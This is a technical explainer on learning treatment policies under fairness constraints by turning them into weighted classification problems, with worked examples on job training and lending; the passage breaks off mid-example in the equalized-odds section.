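# Learning decision policies under fairness constraints by reduction to weighted classification

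## Background: decision policies, fairness constraints and classification with costs

A decision policy is a rule that takes a person's recorded features and returns a decision, such as whether to offer job training, approve a loan or send a reminder. Policy learning is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing such a rule from data to make the average outcome as good as possible. Suppose an employment agency must decide which unemployed people to offer a training course. It has records of who took the course in earlier years, what everyone earned afterwards, and a few features of each person, such as schooling and previous earnings. The agency wants the rule that raises average earnings most. It also wants to offer the course to women and men at similar rates, and the rule that is best for earnings may well break that condition.

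Write π(x) = 1 if the policy treats a person with features x, and π(x) = 0 if it does not. Let A be the person's group, and let V(π) be the policy value, i.e. the average outcome if the agency followed the policy for everyone. The agency's problem is then to

maximise V(π) subject to |E[π(X) | A = a] − E[π(X) | A = b]| ≤ ε,

where a and b are the two groups and ε is the largest gap the agency will accept.

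An analyst can learn a policy under a fairness constraint largely with ordinary classification software. The analyst computes a score for each person, a noisy estimate of how much that person gains from treatment, and sets a penalty for the gap between the groups. The analyst subtracts this penalty from the scores of people whose treatment would widen the gap and adds it to the scores of people whose treatment would narrow it. The analyst then trains a classifier to predict the sign of each adjusted score, weighting each error by the score's size. If the gap is still too wide, the analyst raises the penalty and trains again.

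### Estimating the value of a policy

Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the earnings that would follow the course, and Y(0), the earnings that would follow without it. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of the course on that person. Nobody ever observes it, because the agency either gave the person the course or did not. In these terms the policy value is

V(π) = E[π(X)·Y(1) + (1 − π(X))·Y(0)],

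and for every person in the records one of the two outcomes in the formula is missing.

Recovering V(π) from such records requires assumptions about how the agency made past decisions. Let D = 1 if the agency treated the person and 0 if it did not. The propensity e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x) is the probability of treatment for someone with features x. The assumption of no hidden confounding (economists call it unconfoundedness) is that, among people with the same features, the recorded decision was independent of Y(0) and Y(1). It fails if caseworkers sent the most motivated people to the course and the records don't include motivation, since those people would have earned more anyway. Overlap is the assumption that e(x) stays away from 0 and 1, so that people of every kind appear both with and without treatment. If nobody over 50 took the course, the records contain no direct evidence of its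 effect on them.

When both assumptions hold, the treated people with features x are representative of everyone with features x. The analyst can then recover both averages for the whole population by weighting each treated person by 1/e(x) and each untreated person by 1/(1 − e(x)).

Both assumptions hold by design in a randomised trial. *Who Should Be Treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018) uses data from the US National Job Training Partnership Act Study, which offered a mix of training and job-search help to a random two thirds of 11,204 adults, so the propensity was 2/3 for everyone. Making the offer to all of them would raise earnings over the next 30 months by an estimated $1,157 per person, or $385 after subtracting the average cost of $774. Kitagawa and Tetenov's best rule among those linear in schooling and prior earnings made the offer to 90% of people and gained an estimated $712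 per person after costs. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $107 to a gain of $1,532, so the value of targeting remains very uncertain even with a trial of this size.

Administrative records are harder to work with. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, studied how Switzerland assigned 64,262 unemployed people to training and employment programmes. People with good prospects often found work before a caseworker assigned them to a programme, so they were overrepresented in the untreated group. To correct for this, Bearth and colleagues predicted a programme start date for each untreated person and kept only those still unemployed on that date. They still had to assume that the recorded features captured all other factors that affected both assignment and outcomes.

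If an algorithm made every past recommendation by a fixed formula, each person's propensity is 0 or 1 and overlap fails completely. Zhou (2023) treats this case separately in *Mind the Gap*.

### Predicting a label and choosing a treatment

A binary classifier predicts which of two classes an example belongs to, and its training data contain the correct class for each example. A treatment policy also sorts people into two classes, those to treat and those not to treat, so it can be learned with methods borrowed from classification. But the correct class for a person depends on whether Y(1) exceeds Y(0), and the data never contain that information. Mistakes also differ in severity. Withholding the course from someone who would gain $5,000 is far worse than withholding it from someone who would gain $50, but both add one to a plain count of mistakes.

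Confusing the two tasks has practical consequences. A course may help the people most likely to stay unemployed more than anyone else, or it may not help them at all, and we cannot learn which from an accurate forecast of unemployment. Zhou describes an Austrian profiling tool that gave women and foreign citizens lower predictions, and therefore lower priority for job training. The data protection authority had the tool scrapped. A federal court later overturned that decision, but the data no longer existed by then. The labour agency argued in its defence that the predictions only informed caseworkers, who made the decisions.

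The standard measure of a classifier's mistakes is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Most classifiers predict through a real-valued function g(x), with π(x) = 1 when g(x) ≥ 0. A small change in the parameters of g usually changes no prediction, so the total loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a prediction changes. Gradient descent therefore has no slope to follow. Finding the exact minimum means searching over the ways the boundary g(x) = 0 can split the sample, and their number grows quickly with the number of features.

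Kitagawa and Tetenov could carry out that search with two features. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) point out in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* that computation becomes a serious hurdle with a moderate or large number of features. Most software therefore minimises a surrogate loss, such as the logistic or hinge loss, but under a constraint this substitution can change which policy is learned.

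### Fairness criteria

The simplest way to try to keep a policy from favouring one group is to exclude group membership from its inputs. Kitagawa and Tetenov left race, gender and age out of their rules, reasoning that policy makers usually cannot use them. The policy can still favour one group, because other features carry some of the same information.

Bearth and colleagues trained decision trees to assign programmes and measured how strongly the assigned programme was associated with a person's gender and nationality. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.459 when the tree could use gender and nationality, 0.266 when it could not, and 0.065 for the caseworkers' own assignments. By this measure, even the tree that could not use gender and nationality made assignments about four times as unequal as the caseworkers' were.

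Hence the use of explicit constraints, of which three matter most here. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group:

E[π(X) | A = a] = E[π(X)] for every group a.

Under demographic parity, for example, the agency offers the course to 40% of women and 40% of men. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares demographic parity to the US "four-fifths rule" on hiring, which is less strict and requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Demographic parity suits cases where every group stands to gain from the treatment. It makes little sense for courses in the local language, an example from Bearth and colleagues, because these would only delay native speakers in finding work.

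Equalized odds requires equal rates among people who have the same true label Z:

E[π(X) | A = a, Z = z] = E[π(X) | Z = z] for every group a and both labels z.

A lender satisfies equalized odds if it approves equal shares of each racial group among applicants who would repay, and also approves equal shares among those who would default. Hardt and colleagues proposed this criterion in 2016 to address two defects of demographic parity. A classifier can satisfy demographic parity by predicting carefully for one group and at random for another, as long as it gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate. And if the positive label is more common in one group, even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity. Equalized odds has neither defect, but it requires a label. It is harder to apply to treatments than to loans because the natural label for a treatment such as job training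 would be "gains from the course", which depends on both potential outcomes.

Take-up parity concerns what people actually receive. An agency can often only recommend a treatment. Let T(1) be 1 if a person takes the treatment when the policy recommends it, and T(0) be 1 if the person takes it without a recommendation. Under policy π, take-up is T(π) = π(X)·T(1) + (1 − π(X))·T(0), and Zhou limits the gap

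E[T(π) | A = a] − E[T(π) | A = b] ≤ ε.

One application is a text message that reminds recipients of US food assistance about an interview they must complete to keep their benefits. Take-up parity means that equal shares of white and non-white recipients complete the interview. Sending reminders to both groups at equal rates will not achieve this if one group responds to them less.

All three criteria compare averages of the policy's decisions, or of their direct results, over groups of people fixed in advance. This makes them linear in π, as the reduction requires. Some well-known criteria are not linear in π. Predictive parity, for instance, requires that the people a lender approves repay at the same rate in every group, and the policy itself determines who is approved. Agarwal and colleagues exclude it for that reason, along with calibration.

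### A multiplier is a price

A Lagrange multiplier turns a limit into a price. Let gap(π) be the difference between the groups, and take the limit in one direction only, gap(π) ≤ ε. In place of maximising V(π) under that limit, the analyst maximises

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ·(gap(π) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of violation, in the units of the outcome. If the outcome is earnings and λ is $2,000, a policy that exceeds the limit by one percentage point is penalized $20 per person when compared with other policies. At λ = 0, the agency chooses the policy that would be best without the constraint. As λ rises, policies with a smaller gap start to score higher. Limiting the gap in both directions requires two multipliers, one for each direction.

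This step helps because the gap is a difference of two averages over people, so the total penalty splits into a separate penalty for each person the policy treats. A classifier can handle costs attached to individual decisions.

### Costs, weights and labels

In cost-sensitive classification each example i comes with two costs, C0 for predicting 0 and C1 for predicting 1. The learner looks for the policy with the smallest total

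Σ π(xᵢ)·C1ᵢ + (1 − π(xᵢ))·C0ᵢ.

In weighted classification each example has one label zᵢ and one weight wᵢ, and the learner pays the weight whenever the prediction misses the label, so the total is Σ wᵢ·1{π(xᵢ) ≠ zᵢ}. Agarwal and colleagues use the fact that these are the same problem once one sets

wᵢ = |C0ᵢ − C1ᵢ| and zᵢ = 1 if C0ᵢ ≥ C1ᵢ, otherwise zᵢ = 0.

To see why, note that the label is simply the cheaper prediction. If the policy makes it, the cost is the smaller of C0 and C1. If the policy makes the other one, the cost is that same amount plus the difference between the two. So for every example

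cost = min(C0, C1) + |C0 − C1|·1{π(x) ≠ z}.

The first term does not depend on the policy, so a policy minimises the total cost exactly when it minimises the weighted error.

Suppose the course costs $774 per person and would raise three people's earnings by $2,000, $800 and $300. Withholding it from any of them costs the earnings that person would have gained.

| Person | C0 (no offer) | C1 (offer) | Label | Weight |
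|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 774 | 1 | 1,226 |
| 2 | 800 | 774 | 1 | 26 |
| 3 | 300 | 774 | 0 | 474 |

Offering the course to all three costs $2,322. No policy can avoid $1,848 of this, which is the sum of each person's smaller cost. The remaining $474 is the weight of the one wrong label. Person 2 has little effect on the classifier, and a $50 fairness charge on offering them the course would flip their label.

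### Early history

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argued that a classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected cost, even when another class is more probable. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large credit-card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also showed how to get such decisions from a learner that treats all errors equally, by weighting the training examples. If a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, and correct predictions cost nothing, the learner should predict "positive" only when the probability of that class is above 0.8. Giving each negative example a weight of 4 raises the learner's threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.8.

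Elkan was nonetheless sceptical of reweighting, which had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree learners of the time. He recommended estimating probabilities from the unmodified data and applying the costs afterwards. Most of his analysis concerned a single table of costs for all examples, and he described research on costs that differ between examples as "only just beginning".

In 2003, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe studied classification with examples that each carry their own weight. Their central result, which they called a folk theorem, is that a classifier's weighted error equals the average weight times its ordinary error rate on a population resampled in proportion to the weights. A learner that cannot handle weights can therefore train on a subsample of the data, keeping each example with probability proportional to its weight.

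In the same year Zadrozny connected weighting to the choice of treatments, and Beygelzimer and Langford (2008) extended this connection in *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels*. In their example, a website records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on the others. They divided each weight by the propensity of the recorded choice, and proved that with two choices and rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is never larger than the classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier. Kitagawa and Tetenov observe that this guarantee compares the policy with the best of all rules and does not consider restrictions on the rules allowed. A fairness constraint is such a restriction, and it often excludes the best unconstrained rule.

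Medical statisticians arrived at the same idea in 2012, when Zhao and colleagues recast the choice of treatment as weighted classification. They replaced the zero-one loss with the hinge loss to make the problem computable. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* reviews this line of work. In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues reduced classification under fairness constraints to a sequence of cost-sensitive problems. They still minimized classification error, with a known label for every training example. Zhou later replaced classification error with estimates of policy value and take-up, and used the algorithm from Agarwal and colleagues to learn whom to encourage into treatment.

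## From the value of a policy to weighted classification errors

Without a fairness constraint, the task is simply to find the policy with the highest value. Because π(x) is either 0 or 1, the definition of policy value rearranges to

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)·(Y(1) − Y(0))].

The first term is the average outcome if the agency treated nobody, so it does not depend on the policy. The second term adds the gains of the people the policy treats. The policy uses only features, so only the average gain at each x affects the policy's value. This average is the treatment effect at x, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

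The analyst doesn't need to know τ. Any number ψ that can be computed for each person will do, provided that E[ψ | X] = τ(X), because then E[ψ·π(X)] = E[τ(X)·π(X)]. A number with this property is a score, and

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[ψ·π(X)].

A score can be badly wrong about an individual as long as the errors cancel among people with the same features.

### The value-to-error identity

Most classifiers work with the labels +1 and −1. Let sign(g) be +1 when g ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, so that π = (1 + sign(g))/2. Then

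V(π) = E[Y(0)] + ½·E[ψ] + ½·E[ψ·sign(g(X))],

and only the last term depends on the policy. The product ψ·sign(g) equals |ψ| when the two signs agree and −|ψ| when they differ, i.e.

ψ·sign(g) = |ψ|·(1 − 2·1{sign(g) ≠ sign(ψ)}).

Substitute this into the formula for V(π). The one half cancels the 2, and since ½(ψ + |ψ|) is just the larger of ψ and 0, the result is

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[max(ψ, 0)] − E[|ψ|·1{sign(g(X)) ≠ sign(ψ)}].

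The last term is a weighted classification error with label sign(ψ) and weight |ψ|. Each unit of this error lowers the value by one unit, so maximising value is the same as minimising the error. This is the earlier identity for costs, with C0 − C1 = ψ.

The factor of one half is easy to overlook. Bennett and Kallus (2020), in *Efficient Policy Learning from Surrogate-Loss Classification Reductions*, drop it when they rewrite policy value in ±1 coding. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, account for it by maximising 2V(π) − E[τ(X)], with V measured relative to treating nobody. Both objectives have the same best policy as V, but the difference in value between any two policies is twice as large.

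That matters once the fairness constraint has a multiplier. Suppose a multiplier of $2,000 per unit of gap gives the right policy when the objective is V. An analyst who maximises E[ψ·sign(g)] instead, but still measures the gap in treatment rates, needs a multiplier of $4,000 to get the same policy. If the analyst also measures the gap in ±1 coding, it doubles along with the value. The multiplier then stays at $2,000, but the permitted gap ε has to double.

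### Three scores

Let μ1(x) and μ0(x) be the expected outcomes with and without treatment for people with features x. The three standard scores are

- outcome model: ψ = μ1(X) − μ0(X)
- inverse propensity: ψ = D·Y/e(X) − (1 − D)·Y/(1 − e(X))
- doubly robust: ψ = μ1(X) − μ0(X) + D·(Y − μ1(X))/e(X) − (1 − D)·(Y − μ0(X))/(1 − e(X)).

The first score equals τ(X) by definition. In the second, a share e(x) of the people with features x received treatment. Without hidden confounding, the treated people's average outcome is μ1(x), so the first fraction averages e(x)·μ1(x)/e(x) = μ1(x). The second fraction averages μ0(x) by the same argument, and the difference is τ(x). The doubly robust score adds a correction to the outcome model's estimate, based on the model's prediction error for each person. These errors average zero among both treated and untreated people with features x, so the correction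 leaves the mean at τ(x).

For example, a person with a treatment propensity of 0.5 received treatment and had an outcome of 3. The model predicts 4 with treatment and 2 without. The outcome-model score is 4 − 2 = 2, and the inverse-propensity score is 3/0.5 = 6. The doubly robust score is 2 + (3 − 4)/0.5 = 0, because the person did worse than the model predicted. The record's weight in training is therefore 2, 6 or 0, depending on which score is used.

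In practice the analyst has to estimate μ1, μ0 and usually e, and errors in these estimates affect the scores differently. An outcome-model score inherits any error in the predicted outcomes. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that a linear regression with the wrong functional form can lead to a rule that is worse than the best linear rule, however much data there is. An inverse-propensity score inherits any error in the estimated propensity.

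The doubly robust score multiplies the two errors together. If m is the estimate of μ1 and ê the estimate of e, the treated half of the score has a bias of

(m − μ1)·(ê − e)/ê,

which vanishes when either estimate is right. Suppose the true average outcome with treatment is $20,000, the model predicts $20,500, and the analyst puts a propensity of 0.50 at 0.55. The outcome model alone is off by $500 and inverse weighting alone by about $1,800, but the doubly robust score is off by only about $45. To stop a person's own outcome from influencing the predictions that go into their score, Athey and Wager split the data into folds and score each fold with models trained on the others.

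Scores also exist for agencies that can only recommend a treatment. In Zhou's model, a recommendation affects outcomes only by changing take-up, so its effect is the change in take-up multiplied by the effect of the treatment. If a letter raises enrolment in a course from 10% to 40% among people who would each gain $2,000 from the course, the outcome-model score for sending the letter is $600.

### Labels that are mostly noise

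The label sign(ψ) depends on which treatment the person happened to get and on everything else that affected their outcome, so unlike the class label in an ordinary classification problem, it isn't a fact about the person. If the outcome of the person above had been 2.9 instead of 3, the doubly robust score would have been −0.2 and the label would have been "do not treat".

The labels can mean very little without their weights. Suppose everyone has an outcome of 3 with treatment and 2 without, so treatment helps everyone by 1, and past caseworkers treated 20% of people at random. The inverse-propensity score is 3/0.2 = 15 for each treated person and −2/0.8 = −2.5 for each untreated person. These scores average to 1, the true effect. But 80% of the labels are "do not treat", so a classifier that ignored the weights would learn to treat nobody.

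The weights correct this. Treating everyone incurs a weighted error of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 per person, and treating nobody incurs 0.2 × 15 = 3. The difference of 1 is the treatment effect. The best policy here, treating everyone, disagrees with four out of five labels, so the accuracy reported by classification software does not show how good a policy is. Weighted error is meaningful only as a difference between two policies.

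The noise is also why the analyst has to limit the policies under consideration. If every person in this sample had different features, a flexible enough classifier could match all the labels. It would treat exactly the 20% whom the caseworkers had treated. Its estimated gain would be 0.2 × 15 = 3 per person, but its actual gain would be 0.2 per person, compared with 1 from treating everyone.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews a 2009 result by Stoye on the limiting case of continuous features, where no two people in a sample share the same values. If effects may vary with the features in any way, the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall is to ignore the data and treat each person with probability one half. Learning becomes possible once the analyst limits how effects vary or how complicated the policy may be. Analysts often limit the policy to linear rules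 or shallow decision trees.

Bennett and Kallus note another difference from ordinary classification. When the labels are real classes and a logistic regression is correctly specified, it determines the whole distribution of the label given the features. In policy learning, infinitely many distributions of the scores can lead to the same fitted function, which affects how precisely logistic loss can recover the best policy.

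### Small propensities and shifted outcomes

Dividing by a propensity produces very large weights when the recorded decision was rare. If the treated person with an outcome of 3 had a propensity of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the inverse-propensity score would be 300, and this one record would count as much as fifty records with a weight of 6. The doubly robust score would also be large in magnitude, at 2 + (3 − 4)/0.01 = −98. The outcome-model score would still be 2, but the prediction of 4 would be largely extrapolation because the data would contain so few treated people of this kind.

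For known propensities, Kitagawa and Tetenov's upper bound on the expected shortfall is inversely proportional to the smallest propensity, so it is five times as large at 0.01 as at 0.05. For estimated propensities, they consider trimming, which sets a person's score to zero when the estimate is too close to 0 or 1. The cut-offs move towards 0 and 1 as the sample grows. Trimming removes the extreme weights, but in a finite sample the people whose scores are set to zero no longer affect which policy has the highest estimated value.

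Inverse-propensity weights have another weakness, which appears even in a perfectly run trial. Adding a constant c to every outcome shouldn't matter, since it raises the value of every policy by c. But it changes each score by

c·(D/e(X) − (1 − D)/(1 − e(X))),

which averages zero in the population and usually not in a sample.

If the outcomes are again 3 and 2 but the propensity is 0.5, the scores are 6 and −4. Among 100 people with the same features, the average score is 1.1 if 51 of them happen to be treated and 0.9 if 49 are. Adding 100 to every outcome changes the scores to 206 and −204, and the average becomes 5.1 with 51 treated people and −3.1 with 49. The treatment effect is still 1, but the sign of the average, and so the decision for the whole group, now depends on the random assignment of two people.

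Kitagawa and Tetenov note that this lets a researcher influence the recommended policy just by recoding the outcome. They suggest subtracting the sample mean from every outcome first. In their simulations, this never did much worse than leaving the outcomes unchanged, and it did much better when the average outcome was far from zero.

*Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* (Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues, 2015) considers a very large constant. In a trial with equal propensities, such a constant makes all the weights nearly the same, so the classifier is trained to predict who received the treatment, which was decided by a coin toss. The paper also proves that the analyst may subtract any function of the features, not only a constant. In the population, the subtraction changes the weighted error of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy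 stays the best. In a finite sample, a good choice of function can remove much of the noise.

### Four methods and their baselines

This result makes the main methods easy to compare. Let p be the propensity of the decision the person received, which is e(X) for treated people and 1 − e(X) for untreated people, and let b(X) be the baseline that the analyst subtracts from the outcome Y. All the methods below use a score of (Y − b(X))/p for treated people and −(Y − b(X))/p for untreated people. An outcome above the baseline is evidence for the decision the person received, and an outcome below it is evidence for the other decision.

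| Method | Baseline b(X) | How it finds the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome weighted learning | 0 | Hinge loss with a penalty on complexity |
| Offset tree | ½, for rewards between 0 and 1 | Any classifier, after resampling by weight |
| Empirical welfare maximisation | 0 or the sample mean | Exact search over a limited set of rules |
| Athey and Wager | (1 − e)·μ1 + e·μ0 | Exact search over a limited set of rules |

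Outcome weighted learning (Zhao and colleagues, 2012) requires non-negative outcomes, because a negative weight would make the hinge-loss problem non-convex and hard to solve. With a baseline of 0, each person's label is then the treatment they received. Xin Zhou and colleagues (not the Zhou of *Mind the Gap*) object that the learned policy tends to reproduce the recorded assignments, especially when the policy class is flexible. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) raise the same objection in lecture notes and add that a randomised trial is unlikely to have given most patients their best treatment. Residual weighted learning uses the average of μ1 and μ0 as its baseline, so roughly half of the adjusted outcomes are negative. It replaces the hinge loss with a smoothed ramp loss, which is non-convex, and solves the resulting problem through a series of convex ones.

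The offset tree had handled low outcomes more simply four years earlier. If a reward falls below one half, Beygelzimer and Langford flip the label to the other choice and keep the weight positive. Their guarantee depends on the average weight, and the offset tightens it by halving the largest value that average can take. The average weight would otherwise be the sum of the two expected rewards, which can be as large as 2, but with the offset it is the sum of the two rewards' expected distances from one half, which is at most 1. They found that the bound is smallest when the offset is the median reward given the features.

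Kitagawa and Tetenov's empirical welfare maximisation uses the value estimate directly instead of converting it into a classification problem. They compare the learned rule with the best rule in a restricted set, and use integer programming to find the exact maximum of the estimate within that set. They criticise the hinge-loss approach because it can't be used to choose from a constrained set of rules or under a limit on how many people receive treatment. Opocher credits their article with starting a second wave of theoretical work on policy learning. Kitagawa and colleagues later showed that the same objective can be written in the weighted form, with the outcome's size divided by p as the weight.

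Athey and Wager use the doubly robust score, which can be rearranged into the form above, with the baseline in the last row of the table. When the propensity is one half, this baseline is the average of μ1 and μ0, so the doubly robust and residual-weighted scores are identical. For the person with predictions of 4 and 2, the baseline is 3, which equals the outcome, so the score is 0. Adding a constant to all outcomes does not change the score, provided that the outcome models can shift their predictions by the same amount. In simulations by two other groups, which Kitagawa and Tetenov cite, doubly robust scores performed better than inverse weighting with estimated propensities.

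The score and the optimiser can be chosen separately. For instance, Kosorok and colleagues describe a 2019 method that combines doubly robust scores with a surrogate loss. But Athey and Wager warn that their own guarantees hold only for methods that solve the weighted classification problem exactly, which rules out support vector machines and the usual greedy algorithms for growing trees.

Their theory allows limits on treatment rates within subgroups, because these only shrink the set of permitted policies. But the limits are hard to enforce in computation, since ordinary classification software searches its usual set of functions and cannot exclude the policies that break them.

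### Six people

A small example illustrates the calculations from here on. The population is six people, three in group a and three in group b. Each has different features, and a policy may treat any subset of the six. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scores equal the true effects exactly.

| Person | Group | Score ψ | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 | treat | 5 |
| 2 | a | 3 | treat | 3 |
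| 3 | a | 1 | treat | 1 |
| 4 | b | 2 | treat | 2 |
| 5 | b | −2 | do not treat | 2 |
| 6 | b | −4 | do not treat | 4 |

Without a constraint, the best policy follows every label. It treats people 1 to 4, for a total gain of 5 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 11, and has no weighted error. Treating all six people gets two labels wrong, with weights of 2 and 4, which lowers the gain by 6, from 11 to 5. Treating nobody gets four labels wrong, with a total weight of 11, and the gain is 0.

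With decisions coded as ±1, the sum of ψ·sign(g) is 17 for the best policy and 5 for the policy that treats everyone. The difference is 12, twice the true loss of 6.

The best policy treats all three people in group a and one of the three in group b. The treatment rates are 1 and 1/3, a gap of 2/3.

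## How fairness penalties change the weights and labels

The best policy for the six people has a gap of 2/3, so it violates any limit below 2/3. Classification software will keep returning it unless the analyst changes the scores so that each policy's total score falls by exactly the penalty for its gap. The analyst can do this when each treated person adds a fixed amount to the gap.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, call a disparity measure linear when it has this property, i.e. when there is a function w such that the disparity of every policy π equals E[w·π]. The value of w can differ from person to person, but it cannot depend on the policy. Some gaps also have a part that no policy can change. Constraint number k is then

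E[w_k·π(X)] + c_k ≤ d_k,

where c_k is the unchangeable part and d_k is the limit. The Lagrangian subtracts λ_k times the violation of each constraint from the policy value:

L(π, λ) = E[Y(0)] + E[ψ·π(X)] − Σ λ_k·(E[w_k·π(X)] + c_k − d_k).

Collecting the terms that multiply π(X) gives

L(π, λ) = E[(ψ − Σ λ_k·w_k)·π(X)] + terms that do not depend on π.

The expression in brackets is the adjusted score, ψ_λ = ψ − Σ λ_k·w_k. It stands exactly where ψ stood in the formula for policy value, so the value-to-error identity applies to it without any change. For given multipliers, the best policy is the one that minimises

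E[|ψ_λ|·1{sign(g(X)) ≠ sign(ψ_λ)}].

Each person's new weight is the absolute value of the adjusted score, and the new label is its sign. When there are several constraints, their penalties add up. For example, a cap on the share of people treated has w = 1 for everyone, so its multiplier is subtracted from every score, just as the $774 cost of the course was.

### Six people with a penalty

For demographic parity between two groups, w follows from writing each group's treatment rate as an average over the whole population. Since E[π(X) | A = a] = E[1{A = a}·π(X)]/p_a, the gap between groups a and b is

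E[(1{A = a}/p_a − 1{A = b}/p_b)·π(X)].

So w is 1/p_a for people in group a and −1/p_b for people in group b. In the six-person example, both shares are one half, so w is 2 for group a and −2 for group b. With λ = 0.75, scores fall by 1.5 in group a and rise by 1.5 in group b.

| Person | Group | Score ψ | Adjusted score | New label | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 | 3.5 | treat | 3.5 |
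| 2 | a | 3 | 1.5 | treat | 1.5 |
| 3 | a | 1 | −0.5 | do not treat | 0.5 |
| 4 | b | 2 | 3.5 | treat | 3.5 |
| 5 | b | −2 | −0.5 | do not treat | 0.5 |
| 6 | b | −4 | −2.5 | do not treat | 2.5 |

The penalty has changed the third person's label from "treat" to "do not treat", as well as reweighting the data. In this example, reweighting alone would not change the policy's decisions. The policy may treat any subset of the six people, so it will match every label whatever positive weights the labels have.

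The new best policy treats persons 1, 2 and 4. The treatment rates are 2/3 and 1/3, so the gap has halved to 1/3, and the total gain has fallen from 11 to 10. Person 3 would still gain 1 from treatment, and the flipped label means only that this gain is smaller than the penalty of 1.5 for treating that person. The adjusted scores of the three treated people add up to 8.5, which is the true gain of 10 minus a total penalty of 1.5, so the analyst should report a policy's value using the original scores.

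The open-source library Fairlearn works the same way. It implements the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, and its user guide, *Mitigation*, describes "signed weights" that "relabel and reweight samples". A signed weight is the same as an adjusted score, and Fairlearn computes it from the two costs for each example. The only special requirement for the underlying classifier is that its training function accepts sample weights.

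*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the idea to classification with more than two classes and several fairness constraints at once. Each example has a separate weight for each class, and its adjusted label is the class with the highest positive weight.

### Demographic parity with any number of groups

With more than two groups, Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate instead of comparing the groups in pairs. For group u, the difference E[π(X) | A = u] − E[π(X)] has w = 1{A = u}/p_u − 1. Each group needs two multipliers, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low, but only their difference λ_u matters, and it can be negative. Adding up the penalties for a person in group A gives the adjusted score

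ψ_λ = ψ − λ_A/p_A + Σ_u λ_u.

Agarwal and colleagues derive the corresponding costs for ordinary classification, where Z is the true label:

C0 = 1{Z ≠ 0} and C1 = 1{Z ≠ 1} + λ_A/p_A − Σ_u λ_u.

The difference C0 − C1 equals the adjusted score with ψ set to 1 when Z = 1 and to −1 when Z = 0. All examples therefore start with a weight of 1, and a label flips only if the adjustment opposes it and is larger than 1. In policy learning, scores vary in size, so within a group the labels of people with scores closest to zero flip first.

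The multiplier's size depends on how the analyst writes the constraint. If the constraint limits the gap between the two groups' rates, a single multiplier of 0.75 produces the adjustments in the table. If it instead compares each group's rate with the overall rate, the same adjustments require λ_a = 1.5 and λ_b = 0, because with two groups of equal size, each group's rate differs from the overall rate by only half the gap.

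Whichever form the analyst uses, the adjustments average zero over the population. If δ_a is the amount subtracted from each score in group a, and δ_b the amount subtracted in group b, then

p_a·δ_a + p_b·δ_b = 0.

Agarwal and colleagues use this to search over one number instead of two. It also means that each person in a small group gets a large adjustment. Suppose 90 of an employment agency's 100 clients are men and 10 are women, the men's rate is too high, and the multiplier on the gap is $90. Each man's score falls by 90/0.9 = $100, and each woman's rises by 90/0.1 = $900. The adjustment is larger for women because offering the course to one more woman raises the women's rate by ten percentage points, while lowering the men's rate by ten points means withdrawing the offer from nine men.

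The small group's labels are therefore the most sensitive to the penalty. In this example, a man's label flips if his score was between 0 and $100, while a woman's flips if hers was between −$900 and 0. With this penalty, the agency would offer the course to a woman who can expect to lose $800 from taking it. A demographic-parity constraint can have this effect whenever the smaller group has few people left who would benefit.

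The adjusted score uses each person's group, but the policy need not. The analyst computes the weights and labels from the training records and then gives the classifier only the features X. What matters for such a policy is the average of w among people who share the same features. Zeng and colleagues show that for demographic parity this average is

w(x) = P(A = a | X = x)/p_a − P(A = b | X = x)/p_b.

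If the two groups are the same size and 80% of people with a given set of features belong to group a, then w = 0.8·2 − 0.2·2 = 1.2 for those features. At λ = 0.75, the average score of everyone with those features falls by 0.9, including the 20% who belong to group b. A feature such as a postcode can therefore lower the scores of some members of the group that the constraint is meant to help.

### Equalized odds

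Equalized odds compares treatment rates among people with the same true label, so w depends on the label as well as the group. Let p_(u,z) be the share of the population in group u with label z, and let p_z be the share with label z in all groups together. For group u and label z,

w = 1{A = u, Z = z}/p_(u,z) − 1{Z = z}/p_z.

Agarwal and colleagues obtain the costs

C0 = 1{Z ≠ 0} and C1 = 1{Z ≠ 1} + λ_(A,Z)/p_(A,Z) − Σ_u λ_(u,Z)/p_Z.

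With two groups and two labels, there are four adjustments, one for each combination of group and label. The adjustments for each label average to zero. The analyst needs the true labels only for the training data, to compute the weights.

In this example, a lender's past applicants fall into the four categories below. The lender limits how far group a's approval rate may exceed group b's, with separate limits for people who repaid and people who defaulted. The multiplier for each limit is 0.12. Before the penalty, each person who repaid has a score of 1 and each person who defaulted −1.

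| Category | Share of applicants | Change in score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, repaid | 60% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Group b, repaid | 20% | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| Group a, defaulted | 10% | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Group b, defaulted | 10% | +1.2 | 0.2 |

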